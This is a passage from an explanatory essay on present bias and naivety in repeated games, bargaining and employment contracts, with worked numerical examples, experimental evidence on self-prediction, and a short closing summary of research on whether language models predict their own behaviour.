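(The paper's text says that players who are naive only about themselves take the small share in period 2 that they had expected to take. The table instead has them take 44% of what is left, which is right, because by then both are choosing with β = 0.5 and can see that the other is too.)

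Players who are naive about both themselves and each other do better than players who are right about both, because their beliefs lead them to take a little less in period 1. Given how they will behave in period 2, two players with β = 0.5 would do best, even by their own present-biased standards, if each took 31% in period 1. All the biased players take more than this because each ignores the harm to the other, so both gain if both take a little less. In the one-person version, a sophisticated player who spent more early took only from her own wasteful future self. Here she also takes from her partner, who is doing the same to her.

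Being naive about both raises utility by less than half of one per cent. The last two rows differ much more. Players who know their own weakness but think well of each other do best, and players who see only each other's weakness do worst. In this game, whether players expect their partners to be greedier than themselves matters more than how much they know.

With partial naivety, the outcome moves from the sophisticated case (β̂ = β) to the naive one (β̂ = 1) as β̂ rises. Haan and Hauck also consider partial naivety, but they mistakenly write that this happens as β̂ falls to β. The formula confirms the correct direction. If players make the same error about themselves and each other, they take 41.1% in period 1 with β̂ = 0.5, 40.6% with β̂ = 0.75 and 40.3% with β̂ = 1. The correction also applies to players who are right about their partners, who take 41.1%, 45.0% and 47.8% at those three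 values.

### Why bargaining can fail for ever

Players who are naive only about themselves do even worse when they have to agree on something. Haan and Hauck apply the perception-perfect outcome to a standard bargaining game with no last period, in which A and B take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. If the responder accepts, the game ends. If not, he makes the next proposal a period later.

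With constant discounting, the players agree at once. Suppose A values the next period at a fraction a of the current one, and B at a fraction b. When B proposes, he keeps

(1 − a) / (1 − ab).

He gets more if he is patient or if she is impatient, since the player who minds waiting less can hold out longer. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) tested this in an experiment where each round of disagreement delayed the payoffs by a week or a month, and found that greater patience gave subjects significantly more bargaining power.

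With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 again, both players value the next period at 0.3 today, and both know this. A player who is naive about herself thinks that from tomorrow on she will value the following period at 0.6. Suppose both are naive only about themselves and A proposes first.

A expects that from tomorrow she will be patient and B will be impatient. She thinks that if B refuses her offer, he will keep 0.4/0.82 = 0.488 of the pie when he proposes. That is worth 0.3 × 0.488 = 0.146 to him today, so she offers him 0.146. But B expects that he will be the patient one. He thinks he will keep 0.7/0.82 = 0.854, which is worth 0.256 to him today, so he refuses her offer. In the next period they swap roles, and A refuses B's offer of 0.146 for the same reason. This repeats in every later period, so they never agree and both get nothing.

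A would rather give B the 0.256 he wants and keep 0.744 than have him refuse, which she thinks would leave her with something worth only 0.154. She doesn't offer 0.256 because she is sure that he will accept less.

The table shows what happens when both players have the same kind of beliefs. The figures follow from Haan and Hauck's formulas.

| Each player's beliefs | Offer | Least the other will accept | Result |
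|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 0.231 | 0.231 | Agreement at once |
| Naive about both | 0.188 | 0.188 | Agreement at once |
| Naive only about herself | 0.146 | 0.256 | No agreement |
| Naive only about her partner | 0.256 | 0.146 | Agreement at once |

To avoid the failure, players need to have the same beliefs about who will be patient, but those beliefs don't have to be right. When each is right about both players, they agree immediately, so present bias alone does not cause the failure. Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, proves more generally that sophisticated bargainers with this kind of present bias have only one equilibrium, which involves no delay. When each is naive about both players, they have the same wrong beliefs about the future, and the offer is exactly what the responder expects, so naivety alone does not cause the failure either.

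If A is naive about both and B is right about both, the outcome depends on who starts. If A starts, she offers 0.188, which B refuses because he wants 0.231. In the next period, B offers A 0.231, and she accepts because she would have settled for 0.188. If B starts, they agree at once.

If players are right about their partners, any error about themselves prevents agreement. With β̂ = 0.51, each proposer offers 0.229 and each responder holds out for 0.231, so they lose the whole pie forever over a gap of 0.2% of it. It is hard to believe that people would behave this way, because a proposer who was even slightly unsure what her partner would accept would offer a little more to be safe, which would close such a small gap.

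With a larger gap, the result depends on the players never learning. Each refusal should surprise the proposer, who was certain that her partner would accept. But in the model, she learns nothing from it about either of them and makes the same offer on her next turn. Haan and Hauck concede that with learning, the players might reach a deal after many periods instead of never. In Akin's model, naive players who can learn their type reach no agreement before a critical date. A long delay is therefore a more plausible prediction than permanent failure, though the players still lose from it because the pie loses value while they wait.

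This could also be a problem for repeated cooperation, because partners usually have to negotiate an agreement before they can keep it. Two people might both be willing to keep a fair agreement but never reach one, because each is waiting for the other to show impatience.

### Pretending to be present-biased

If people expect less of someone with poor self-control, a person with good self-control may want to appear to lack it. Turan studies this possibility in *Intentional time inconsistency*. One example is a colleague who seems to have a severe procrastination problem but is simply shirking.

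In Turan's model, two players share a resource that regrows, such as a fishery. If they leave an amount s, next period's stock is s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Both players have logarithmic utility and discount at a constant rate, so neither has present bias. But one player thinks there is some probability that the other does.

Let m stand for αδ. His best reply is always to take a fraction 1 − m of whatever she leaves. With m = 0.8, for example, he takes a fifth of it. If he knew that she was patient, they would each take 16.7% of the stock every period. If she took 20% instead, he would take a fifth of the remaining 80%, which is only 16% of the stock.

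She would like to take 20% every period, but if he knew she was patient, he would not expect her to keep doing so, because her best reply to his taking 16% is to take 16.8%. However, he suspects that she has β = 0.8 and would therefore take 20%, so he accepts it as something she may be unable to help. If she ever took less, he would conclude that she had been patient all along, and both would go back to taking 16.7%. She therefore keeps taking 20%, and he never sees anything that would change his mind. This happens however strongly he suspected her at the start.

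In general, the best β to imitate equals m. If the players differ in patience, the best β depends on her partner's discount factor, not her own. With m = 0.8, imitating someone with a β below about 0.65 would deplete the stock so much that she would be better off behaving normally. Even when she imitates the best β, her partner loses more than ten times as much utility as she gains.

She can also choose whether to act naive or sophisticated. With logarithmic utility this makes no difference, because both types take the same amount, but with other utility functions it does. If players care more about smoothing their consumption, she usually does better by imitating a sophisticated person, as long as the bias she imitates is mild.

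The pretence works because he cannot punish her without hurting himself, and because he responds only to what she takes. Turan describes it as a strategy for settings where trust and reputation are secondary. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by looking weak-willed to a partner who plays grim trigger. She could gain if the agreement allowed for weakness, for instance by giving a player who "can't help it" another chance to make amends. This is a reason to base forgiveness on what a player does afterwards rather than on her excuse.

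### Promises that a naive partner will never collect

A player who understands her partner's naivety can also exploit it directly. The perception-perfect outcome cannot represent this, because it assumes that each player thinks everyone shares her beliefs. Models of employment drop this assumption for the employer, who knows the worker's β and β̂, but keep it for the worker, who believes the employer sees her as she sees herself.

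*When Protection Becomes Exploitation* (Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues, 2023) sets out a three-period version. A firm offers a contract that the worker can leave at any time, but that the firm can end only by paying a firing cost. The worker is paid for effort in the same period, so present bias alone does the worker no harm. For simplicity, δ = 1.

The following numbers fit their formulas. In each period, the worker produces 100 and her effort costs her 40. She would get 20 outside the firm, so she needs a wage of 60 to take the job. Firing her costs the firm 20. A sophisticated worker gets 60 in every period. If the worker is naive with β = 0.5, the firm offers her 45 in period 1, followed by a choice between two paths.

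| Wage | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career path | 45 | 30 | 120 |
| Ordinary path | 45 | 60 | 60 |

In period 1, the worker plans to take the career path, which gives her −10 in period 2 and 80 in period 3 after subtracting the cost of effort. That totals 70, compared with 40 on the ordinary path. She counts future payoffs at half their value, so she thinks the job is worth 5 + 35 = 40, the same as she would get elsewhere, and she accepts the low starting wage.

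In period 2, she compares the two paths again. The career path is now worth −10 + 40 = 30, and the ordinary path is worth 20 + 10 = 30. The firm has set the wages so that she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then takes the ordinary path. (In practice, the firm could add a penny to make sure.) She therefore never gets the 120. Viewed from period 1, the job was worth 25 to her, not 40, and the firm has saved 15 on her wages.

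The size of her error makes no difference here either. With β̂ = 0.51, she expects to value the career path at 30.8 and the ordinary path at 30.2, so she still plans to take the career path and accepts 45. The firm can offer the same contract to anyone whose β̂ is above her β. In both bargaining and employment, one party makes an offer that should leave the other exactly indifferent, so the slightest error changes the decision. In the common-pool game, where players choose amounts, a small error changes the outcome only slightly.

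Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2016), in *Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents are Present Biased*, had already shown that such a relationship can last for ever. In every period the worker can begin the career path, which starts with an unpleasant probation period. She always plans to begin next period. It is the same pattern as the penance that was always due tomorrow, except that the firm has designed it. Her loss in each period is

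β(1 − β) × δ²/(1 − δ) × (the surplus from employing her).

Suppose the output, effort cost and outside option are the same, there is no firing cost, and δ = 0.6. The surplus is then 40, and the worker earns 51 in every period instead of 60, a loss of 9, because she believes that she will earn 100 forever after one period at a wage of 30.

The loss is greatest at β = 0.5. Someone with a β near 1 would take the career path unless the firm made it much less attractive, and someone with a β near 0 hardly cares about promises. Greater long-run patience (a higher δ) increases the loss because the worker gives more weight to rewards they never receive. At δ = 0.8, the worker loses 32 in every period and earns only 28. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, long-run patience helped players cooperate.

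Making the firm's promises more credible also hurts the worker. In the three-period example, the firm can credibly promise her at most 120 in the last period, because at any higher wage it would rather fire her and pay the firing cost of 20. Without that cost, it could promise only 100 and would have to pay her 50 in period 1 instead of 45. A minimum wage doesn't help her either. If the law required at least 60, the firm would demand enough extra work in period 1 to raise her effort cost from 40 to 55, leaving her no better off.

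As evidence, Englmaier and colleagues cite Leonardi and Pica's study of a 1990 Italian reform that made it more expensive for small firms to fire people. Wages fell slightly, mainly for young workers and those starting new jobs, while the wages of established employees did not change. The model predicts this pattern. But Leonardi and Pica explained the fall by bargaining, and nobody measured whether the workers were naive, so the reform is only weak evidence that firms exploit naivety.

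The 2016 paper shows that the firm can keep offering the worker the same contract until she learns her β exactly, even if she lowers her β̂ after each failure. This follows from the model, but it requires her to keep trusting her forecast after it has failed every time. A real worker might give up on the career path without ever working out her β, because she notices that she has never taken it or that none of her older colleagues did.

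Competition protects her better, since in the 2016 model her loss shrinks as her bargaining power grows and disappears if she has all of it. The loss also depends on the firm being able to commit itself years ahead. According to Englmaier and colleagues, Fahn and Seibel found in a 2022 paper that naive workers may even benefit where firms cannot commit to long-term contracts. These workers overestimate how far their wages will fall later, so they accept smaller cuts now.

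## Working out what happens when a self-prediction fails

The bargainers who never agree and the worker who never starts the career path repeat the same wrong prediction forever and never question it. Most people would wonder why they had been wrong. A naive player who was certain she would cooperate today but has just defected needs an explanation, and her next move depends on which one she finds.

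When a fully naive player defects, Bayes' rule cannot determine her new beliefs. She had given zero probability both to being biased and to defecting, so applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Any theory of what she believes next has to add an assumption.

### Learning from refusals

In Akin's model, a partially naive woman bargains with a man who has no present bias. The model avoids the problem of a zero probability because she always thinks there is some chance that she will be impatient in future. Each refused offer raises her estimate of that chance. He knows her true β and knows that she learns from refusals, but she does not expect her own views to change.

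He may want to teach her, because naivety makes her a tougher bargainer. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.98, a fully naive woman refuses any opening offer below 24.7% of the pie, since she thinks she could get about half in the next round. A sophisticated woman knows she would get less than 4% in the next round, so she accepts 1.9% now.

In Akin's learning rule, she starts as if she had already watched herself on n occasions and been impatient on k of them. Every refusal, whether his or hers, counts as one more occasion of impatience. After m refusals,

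β̂ = 1 − (1 − β)(k + m)/(n + m).

The table applies Akin's formulas with k = 1 and n = 10. The man makes the offers in rounds 0, 2, 4 and so on.

| Refusals so far | β̂ | Least she will accept | His share | His share, valued from round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 11.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 0.875 | 6.1% | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 4.6% | 95.4% | 88.0% |

The naive player's opponent does best by waiting for two refusals. He opens with an offer that she is sure to turn down, rejects her counter-offer of 84% for him, and in round 2 offers her 6.1%, which she accepts. Akin proves that such a game always has a critical date before which the players never agree. From then on, they agree as soon as he makes an offer. He never accepts her offers, because she offers him what she thinks he could get by refusing and doesn't take into account that a refusal also lowers her opinion of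 her own patience.

Learning more slowly would help her. If she started with k = 10 and n = 100, her β̂ would again be 0.95, but two refusals would barely change it, so he would gain too little from waiting and would give her 11.2% at once. Waiting is also worthwhile for him only if he is patient. In a simpler version, a fully naive woman learns the full extent of her bias from a single refusal. With β = 0.5, he provokes that refusal only if δ is above about 0.906, so he would settle immediately at the δ of 0.6 used in most of the earlier examples.

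The weak point is the lesson she draws from his refusal. She expected him to accept her offer, so the refusal seems to be evidence about him, but Akin assumes that it makes her reflect on herself. The rule seems more natural in another of Akin's examples, where a student is surprised by their own behaviour. The student buys a gym pass each term, hardly uses it, and eventually stops buying one.

### Whose bias she discovers

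A player who realises that she is present-biased then has to decide whether her partner is biased too, and whether he has realised anything about her. Gans and Landry (2022), in *I'm not sure what to think about them*, find that the outcome of a joint project can depend heavily on the "direction" in which naive players revise these beliefs. In some situations, a player who discovers her own present bias becomes more willing to work for a future reward.

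That sounds backwards, since the discovery makes the reward worth less to her than she had expected. A constructed example shows how it can happen. Two partners need one of them to finish a task today. Whoever does it loses 2 immediately, and both gain 10 in the next round. With δ = 0.6, the 10 is worth 6 today to a patient player and 3 to a player with β = 0.5. They choose at the same time, and each would like the other to do the work.

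Beforehand, two naive players expect to be patient. If they treat the situation symmetrically, each expects that she and the other player will each work with probability 2/3. Working would then be worth 6 − 2 = 4 and shirking 2/3 × 6 = 4, so both would be indifferent between the two. On the day, A finds that the reward is worth only 3 to her. Working is now worth 3 − 2 = 1, and shirking is worth 3 times the probability that B works. She will work only if she thinks that probability is below 1/3.

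| What A now believes | What she expects B to do | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Only she is biased, and B has not noticed | Work with probability 2/3 | Shirks |
| Both are biased, but B still thinks that A is patient | Shirk | Works |
| Both are biased, and B knows it but thinks A has noticed only her own bias | Work | Shirks |
| Both are biased, and both know everything about each other | Work with probability 1/3 | Works with probability 1/3 |

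In the third row, B thinks A has noticed only her own bias, so he expects her to shirk and does the task himself. A can therefore leave it to him.

In the second row, A is certain to work, although she had expected to work only two times in three. Her own bias makes the reward less attractive, but discovering her partner's bias persuades her that nobody else will do the job. *Procrastination in Teams*, an earlier paper by Gans and Landry, describes this as introspection and "extrospection" having opposite effects on motivation.

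The pair do best if they reach different conclusions. If A holds the beliefs in the first row and B holds the equivalent of those in the second, exactly one of them works. If both stop at the first row, neither works, and if both stop at the second, both work and one of them wastes the effort. Perfect mutual understanding is no better, because both then shirk with probability 4/9. This fits the earlier paper's conclusions that differences between teammates are valuable and that thinking too little or too much can cause inefficiency.

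None of this applies to grim trigger, because A works in the joint task when she expects B not to, but under grim trigger she cooperates only if she expects him to cooperate later. In the earlier game with rising costs, cooperation started only when each player was naive about both players' present bias, so it would not have started if either player had discovered either bias in advance.

### Blaming something else

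A person can also accept that she behaved differently from her forecast and still believe she is as patient as she thought. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model someone who never revises β̂ but does revise her other beliefs. She remembers what she did but not exactly why, so she infers her reasons by assuming she was as patient as she thinks she is.

The following numbers fit their formulas. Each week, a woman with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 1 decides how many evenings to go out. If her enjoyment that week is φ and each evening out does harm κ later, she goes out φ − βκ times but expects to go out φ − β̂κ times. Half of φ comes from her permanent taste for going out and half from that week's circumstances. Each averages 5, and κ is 2.

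| | Evenings she predicts | Evenings she goes out |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 | 4 |
| After long experience | 5 | 5 |
| Just after the harm rises from 2 to 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| After long experience of the greater harm | 5 | 5 |

At first she goes out once more than she predicted. She concludes that she enjoys it more than she thought, and this new belief makes her go out even more. The process stops when she believes her taste is 7. She then predicts 7 − 2 = 5 evenings, and she goes out ½ × 7 + ½ × 5 − 1 = 5 times. Her behaviour now matches her prediction, so it gives her no reason to change her belief. Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a self-observation equilibrium.

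Her forecasts are now right on average, yet she is worse off than when they were wrong. Three evenings would be best by her long-run standards. Even with her present bias, she would choose only four if she knew her real taste. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a false self-view always makes behaviour worse in this way when the uncertainty is about how much of something to do.

She makes the same mistake when incentives change. When the harm rises to 3, she expects to cut back by a whole evening but cuts back by only half of one. She explains this by deciding that she enjoys going out even more, and with these numbers she ends up back at five. She would also start over in a new setting, just as someone who has learned that she cannot keep to one diet may still be sure she will keep to the next.

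A similar mistake could spoil an agreement, if the players cannot see exactly what they gain by defecting. Return to the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains 2, and a naive player with β = 0.5 always expects to start cooperating tomorrow. A patient player would cooperate for any gain up to 3. Suppose that after many defections she decides that the gain must be 3.2. She now correctly predicts that she will defect, and she still thinks she is patient. Then circumstances change and the true gain falls by 1, from 2 to 1. A sophisticated player with the same β would cooperate, because she values the later losses at 1.5. The naive player believes that the gain is 2.2, so she defects today while expecting to cooperate tomorrow. (This example extends the idea to a game and is not in the paper.)

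The best evidence that people do this comes from payday loans. Heidhues and colleagues reinterpret estimates by Allcott and co-authors, who found a β of 0.73 and a β̂ of 0.92 among inexperienced borrowers, and 0.86 for both among experienced ones. If borrowers had learned how present-biased they were, β̂ should have fallen to about 0.73. Instead, the measured β rose most of the way to the inexperienced borrowers' β̂, as it would if borrowers had come to overestimate their need for money and researchers had treated those beliefs as correct. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how strongly they would respond to a reward for borrowing less. The fit is not exact, since β̂ also fell, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that accurate forecasts are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

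False explanations are not always harmful. Heidhues and colleagues describe someone who keeps putting off work and concludes that she must usually be very busy. On an ordinary day, she therefore thinks she has unusually little to do, and does the work. In theory, she could end up working exactly as a person without present bias would, although the researchers expect this result to be very sensitive to the details.

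### Remembering it wrongly

People who remember doing better than they did have fewer failed predictions to explain. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, asked 1,242 members of an American university gym how often they had gone in the past 100 days, and compared the answers with their membership card records. Members recalled going on 32% of days but had gone on 23%. They were also too optimistic about the next four weeks. Those who weren't paid to attend predicted that they would go on 41% of days but went on 26%.

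Members who overestimated their past attendance by ten percentage points more also overestimated their future attendance by about three points more. Sial and colleagues then split the members at the median memory error and estimated β and β̂ for each half.

| | β | β̂ | Share of her bias that a member foresees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller memory error | 0.54 | 0.78 | 47% |
| Larger memory error | 0.55 | 0.89 | 25% |

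The groups are almost equally present-biased, but the one with worse memories is much less aware of its bias. Its members were also willing to pay less to change their behaviour, at $0.97 for one extra future visit compared with $2.53 in the other group.

Members seem to have forgotten many of the days when they didn't visit. Each extra real visit added almost one visit to the number they recalled, so they can't have forgotten many visits. But their totals were too high, so they must have assumed they had visited on some of the days they forgot. Sial and colleagues calculate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day with a visit than a day without one.

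A person with such a memory can hold a false belief indefinitely. In one of their examples, a woman goes to the gym on 25 days out of 100. She remembers all 25 visits but only half of the other 75 days, and she thinks she forgets both kinds of day equally often. Of the 62.5 days she remembers, 25 are visits, so she believes she goes 40% of the time, and nothing she remembers contradicts this.

The study does not show that bad memory causes naivety. Someone who already thinks she is disciplined will fill the gaps in her memory with visits, which would produce the same correlation. Sial and colleagues say that both directions are possible.

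In a repeated game, a faulty memory also causes misunderstandings between the players. Under grim trigger and penance, each player's move depends on what has happened so far. If A has forgotten some of her own defections and B has not, she may think the agreement is still in force when he thinks it has ended.

### How the partner responds

B also has to explain A's defection, and he may decide that she does not care about the future. Aramendia and Wen (2020), in *Myopic perception in repeated games*, study what happens if everyone draws this conclusion about anyone who deviates. The standard folk theorems require players to be patient and to keep believing that the others are patient, even after someone deviates. Under "myopic perception", the other players no longer treat the deviator as a patient, long-run player.

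In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about today always defects. Once B believes A is such a player, he has no reason to cooperate with her again, and she has no reason to cooperate with him. Penance becomes impossible because he does not believe she would cooperate after it. Every forgiving agreement therefore turns into grim trigger.

This changes what they can sustain before anyone defects. With the payoffs used for penance, defecting gains a player 0.5 and each round of mutual defection lowers her payoff by 2. Suppose δ = 0.6 and the agreed punishment for a lone defection is one round of mutual defection. For a player with β = 0.3, the discounted loss from that punishment is only 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 gain, so it doesn't deter her. If she knows that B would never trust her again, the discounted loss is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and she cooperates.

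A naive player may not know this. She thinks of herself as patient and may assume that B does too, so she expects him to forgive her after one round. She defects to gain 0.5 and loses 0.9. The harsher response deters only players who foresee it, and after an accident it ends cooperation that both players were willing to resume.

Aramendia and Wen also find a case in which myopic perception removes bad outcomes. Suppose a one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives everyone more than any other outcome. Patient players who repeat this game can sometimes keep playing a worse outcome, because each fears punishment for departing from it. Under myopic perception, the repeated game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which players choose the one-round equilibrium every round. This result doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because its one-round equilibrium is worse for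 both players than mutual cooperation.

### When repetition cures naivety

Repetition can teach a player about her bias only if her forecasts fail. In the version of the rising-cost game where the cost reaches 1.7 in round five, two naive players correctly predict that they will cooperate in the first four rounds. Until cooperation ends, their experience seems to confirm that they are patient. Similarly, a naive member of a successful team overestimates how hard she would work alone, but she does not find this out while she stays in the team.

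When forecasts do fail, a player may need many failures before she stops procrastinating. Suppose that a player with β = 0.5 owes a penance and always expects to do it in the next round. She stops putting it off once β̂ falls below about 0.56. Under Akin's learning rule, again with k = 1 and n = 10, that takes 72 failed forecasts. If she started with the firmer belief, k = 10 and n = 100, it would take 711. If the chance of another round were δ = 0.6, the relationship would almost certainly end first.

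She does not need to learn her β exactly, though. Bargainers who are naive only about themselves do, so they are harder to cure.

Learning also does not always restore cooperation. If present bias alone makes two players defect in every round, experience could only teach them to stop expecting cooperation tomorrow. That would help them only if they could leave the game for a better option.

The gym study gives little support for the idea that better records correct people's forecasts. Its participants had been members for 1,001 days on average. Sial and colleagues showed some of them a graph of their visits over the previous 20 weeks, but the graph alone had no effect on their forecasts. Forecasts were somewhat more realistic when members were also told that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by a day a week, so learning about other people's mistakes may have helped them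 more than seeing their own records. Members with worse memories did not respond more strongly to the graph, with or without this added information.

People might learn more from a record of their reasons than from a record of their actions. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, the woman who goes out too often would learn her true taste if she remembered how tempting going out had been each week. She would then go out four times a week instead of five. But she would still predict three, because the model never lets her revise β̂, her belief about her own present bias. A real person in her position would have nothing else left to blame for the error, and might begin to suspect that she is more present-biased than she thought.

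## Measuring how well people and language models predict their own behaviour

People who explain away their failed forecasts may never discover how present-biased they are, but a researcher can estimate it. This requires knowing what a person wants her future self to do, what she predicts she will do, and what she does when the time comes.

### Estimating β and β̂ separately

The standard method uses dull work for pay.

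1. Some weeks ahead, ask the participant how many tasks she wants to do on a certain date at a given wage. There must be some chance that this answer will count.
2. Ask her how many tasks she thinks she will choose if she gets the same question on the day.
3. On the day, let her choose again and start work at once.

All the wages arrive after the work is over, so on the day only the effort is immediate. Suppose that each task pays w, that doing e tasks costs ke²/2 in effort, and that δ = 1. In advance, β reduces the pay and the effort equally, so she asks for w/k tasks. On the day it reduces only the pay, so she chooses βw/k. She expects her future bias to be β̂, so she predicts β̂w/k. This gives

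β = tasks chosen on the day / tasks chosen in advance,

β̂ = tasks predicted / tasks chosen in advance.

For example, if she asks for 40 tasks, predicts 36 and then chooses 32, her β is 0.8 and her β̂ is 0.9, so she foresees half of her bias. These ratios hold only if the work gets unpleasant at the rate assumed here. If it gets unpleasant faster, the same drop in tasks reflects a larger bias, so researchers offer several wages to estimate how quickly the work gets unpleasant.

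In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose how much transcription to do over seven weeks. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and their estimated β was 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin report that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias, which would put β̂ at about 0.97 or 0.98. The gym members in the study by Sial and colleagues foresaw more of their present bias, between a quarter and a half.

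Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, also asked participants to predict each other's behaviour. Participants' actual β was 0.82. Their predictions implied a β of 0.87 for other people and a β̂ of 1.03 for themselves, which means they expected to have no present bias.

In the experiment described in the 2016 version of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, participants logged in once a week for four weeks and pressed a key whenever an asterisk appeared on the screen. They could choose up to 70 extra one-minute rounds, at 10 to 30 cents each. Some predicted their own future choices, some predicted the others' average choice, and some did both. When choosing in advance, they asked for 30.0 rounds on average, but on the day they chose 26.5. They expected other people's choices to fall by about 1.4 rounds and their own by almost nothing. Of the 364 people who signed up, 198 finished the experiment. If the more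 present-biased people were more likely to leave, as they were in Kim's weekly experiment, the average β was lower in the whole group than among those who finished.

Fedyk also surveyed 57 accounting students who had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor. On average, they predicted that they would email their choice 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would do so 9 days before. They actually did so an average of 7 days before. The survey could not separate naivety about self-control from ordinary optimism about free time, so Fedyk needed the experiment with the asterisks to distinguish them.

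These estimates describe a person who is naive about herself and nearly right about her partner, the combination that did worst when players shared a resource. In the original prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 5, the critical value is 2/3. Her β of 0.82 is above that, so she would cooperate and correctly predict that she would. If the critical value were 0.85, she would defect today and expect both players to cooperate from tomorrow. If it were 0.9, she would still believe that she would be patient enough to cooperate in future, but she would expect her partner to defect.

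### How the measurements can go wrong

A forecast can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A participant who tells a researcher she will do 36 tasks may do 36 just to be consistent, and paying her for an accurate forecast gives her another reason to match it.

Suppose the participant in the example above earns 20 cents a task, plus a bonus of 10 cents if she does exactly as many as she predicted. Without the bonus, she would prefer to do 32 tasks on the day, but doing 36 makes her only 4 cents worse off, because the extra wages cover most of the extra effort. The bonus comes later but is still worth 8 cents to her now, so she does 36. The researcher then estimates her β at 0.9 instead of 0.8 and concludes that she predicts herself perfectly.

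A sophisticated participant could use the bonus as a commitment device by predicting 37 tasks, knowing that the bonus was just large enough to make her do them. A fully naive participant would predict 40 and then ignore the bonus, because doing eight extra tasks would make her 16 cents worse off. A 40-cent bonus would make her do all 40 tasks, and she would then appear to have no present bias.

Fedyk therefore offered the bonus to only half of the participants and varied it between 10 and 40 cents. The results were similar with and without the bonus, and across bonus sizes, so the bonus probably did not distort them much.

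Uncertainty can also look like naivety. A participant who is unsure how busy she will be may do fewer tasks than she predicted on one date and more on another. These errors should roughly cancel over many dates, whereas errors from naivety all go in the same direction. Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse, because someone who thinks she has a 70% chance of cooperating will probably say "yes" if asked whether she will cooperate. If a hundred such people say "yes" and are right about their chances, about thirty will defect. Asking for a probability avoids this problem.

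Measured present bias also depends on how likely a choice is to count. Experiments like Fedyk's collect several decisions for each date and then carry out one at random. Reddinger (2025) compared choices of this kind with choices that were certain to count, using 30 to 50 minutes of work, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to count. Every move counts in a repeated game, so players may be much more present-biased than the usual estimates. Someone with a measured β of 0.82 might then have a β in the game below the 2/3 that grim trigger requires in the original prisoner's dilemma.

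How a participant feels when she answers can also affect the result. Augenblick and Rabin found that people asked for 4–12% fewer tasks if they had just finished some, even when the new tasks were for another day. They called this projection bias, because people project their current feelings onto the future. Someone who forecasts while she is fresh may therefore overestimate how much she will do when she is tired, whatever her β̂. Fedyk controlled for this by having everyone do a warm-up of varying length first. But participants who were more naive about themselves than about others also tended to be too optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have. The experiment's measure of β̂ may therefore partly reflect mistaken expectations about the work.

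### Predicted and actual cooperation

People also mispredict whether they will cooperate. Epley and Dunning (*Feeling "holier than thou"*, 2000) found that participants consistently overestimated how generously they would act but predicted other people's generosity much more accurately. Dunning (*The paradox of knowing*, 2013) gives the figures for a laboratory prisoner's dilemma and two other cases.

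| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

Uncertainty could explain some of the gap. If the 84% who predicted cooperation each had a 70% chance of cooperating, and the other 16% each had a 15% chance, 61% would cooperate even if everyone judged their own chances correctly. But Epley and Dunning also found that people were less willing to use information about how most people behave when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting someone else's, which suggests a real error.

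The error may not come from present bias. People may think they are kinder than they are without expecting to become more patient. To show that present bias caused the error, a researcher would have to vary when the payoffs arrive and see whether the error changed too.

In repeated games, there is better evidence about what people expect of their partners. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas what they thought the other player would do. Their predictions were generally accurate. According to an earlier version of the study, players were slightly too pessimistic early in games of unknown length and slightly too optimistic late in games with a known last round. The 2021 version adds that players tended to overestimate how many others shared their strategy and underestimate how many used less cooperative ones.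 This gives some support to Haan and Hauck's assumption that players expect others to see things as they do, although real players do so only partly.

No experiment appears to measure both β̂ and repeated cooperation in the same people. Kim's weekly experiment came closest, but it did not measure β̂.

Researchers could fill the gap by combining existing methods. Suppose people play one round a week against a robot that uses grim trigger, and are paid for each round the same day. With the original payoffs and a 53% chance of another round, the critical β is about 0.9. Someone with a β of 0.82 would defect in round one whether or not she was naive. A week earlier, she would have predicted cooperation if she was naive and defection if she was sophisticated. A second group would make the same forecasts and choices but receive every payoff a month later, so that β played no part. If these people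 also cooperated less than they predicted, at least some of the error would have another cause. The work task would provide a separate estimate of everyone's β and β̂.

### What language models can predict about themselves

Researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An early paper, Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), argued that these models can learn about themselves by introspection. But according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), the models in earlier work needed fine-tuning (additional training) before they showed strong signs of it. The 2025 paper also questions the usual test, which checks whether a model predicts its own outputs better than another model's. A model could pass this test without introspection, because the two models may differ in their training data or in how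 they learn.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour without fine-tuning them to do so. In one task, a model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times and chose between two actions each time. The researchers also asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.02). GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were.

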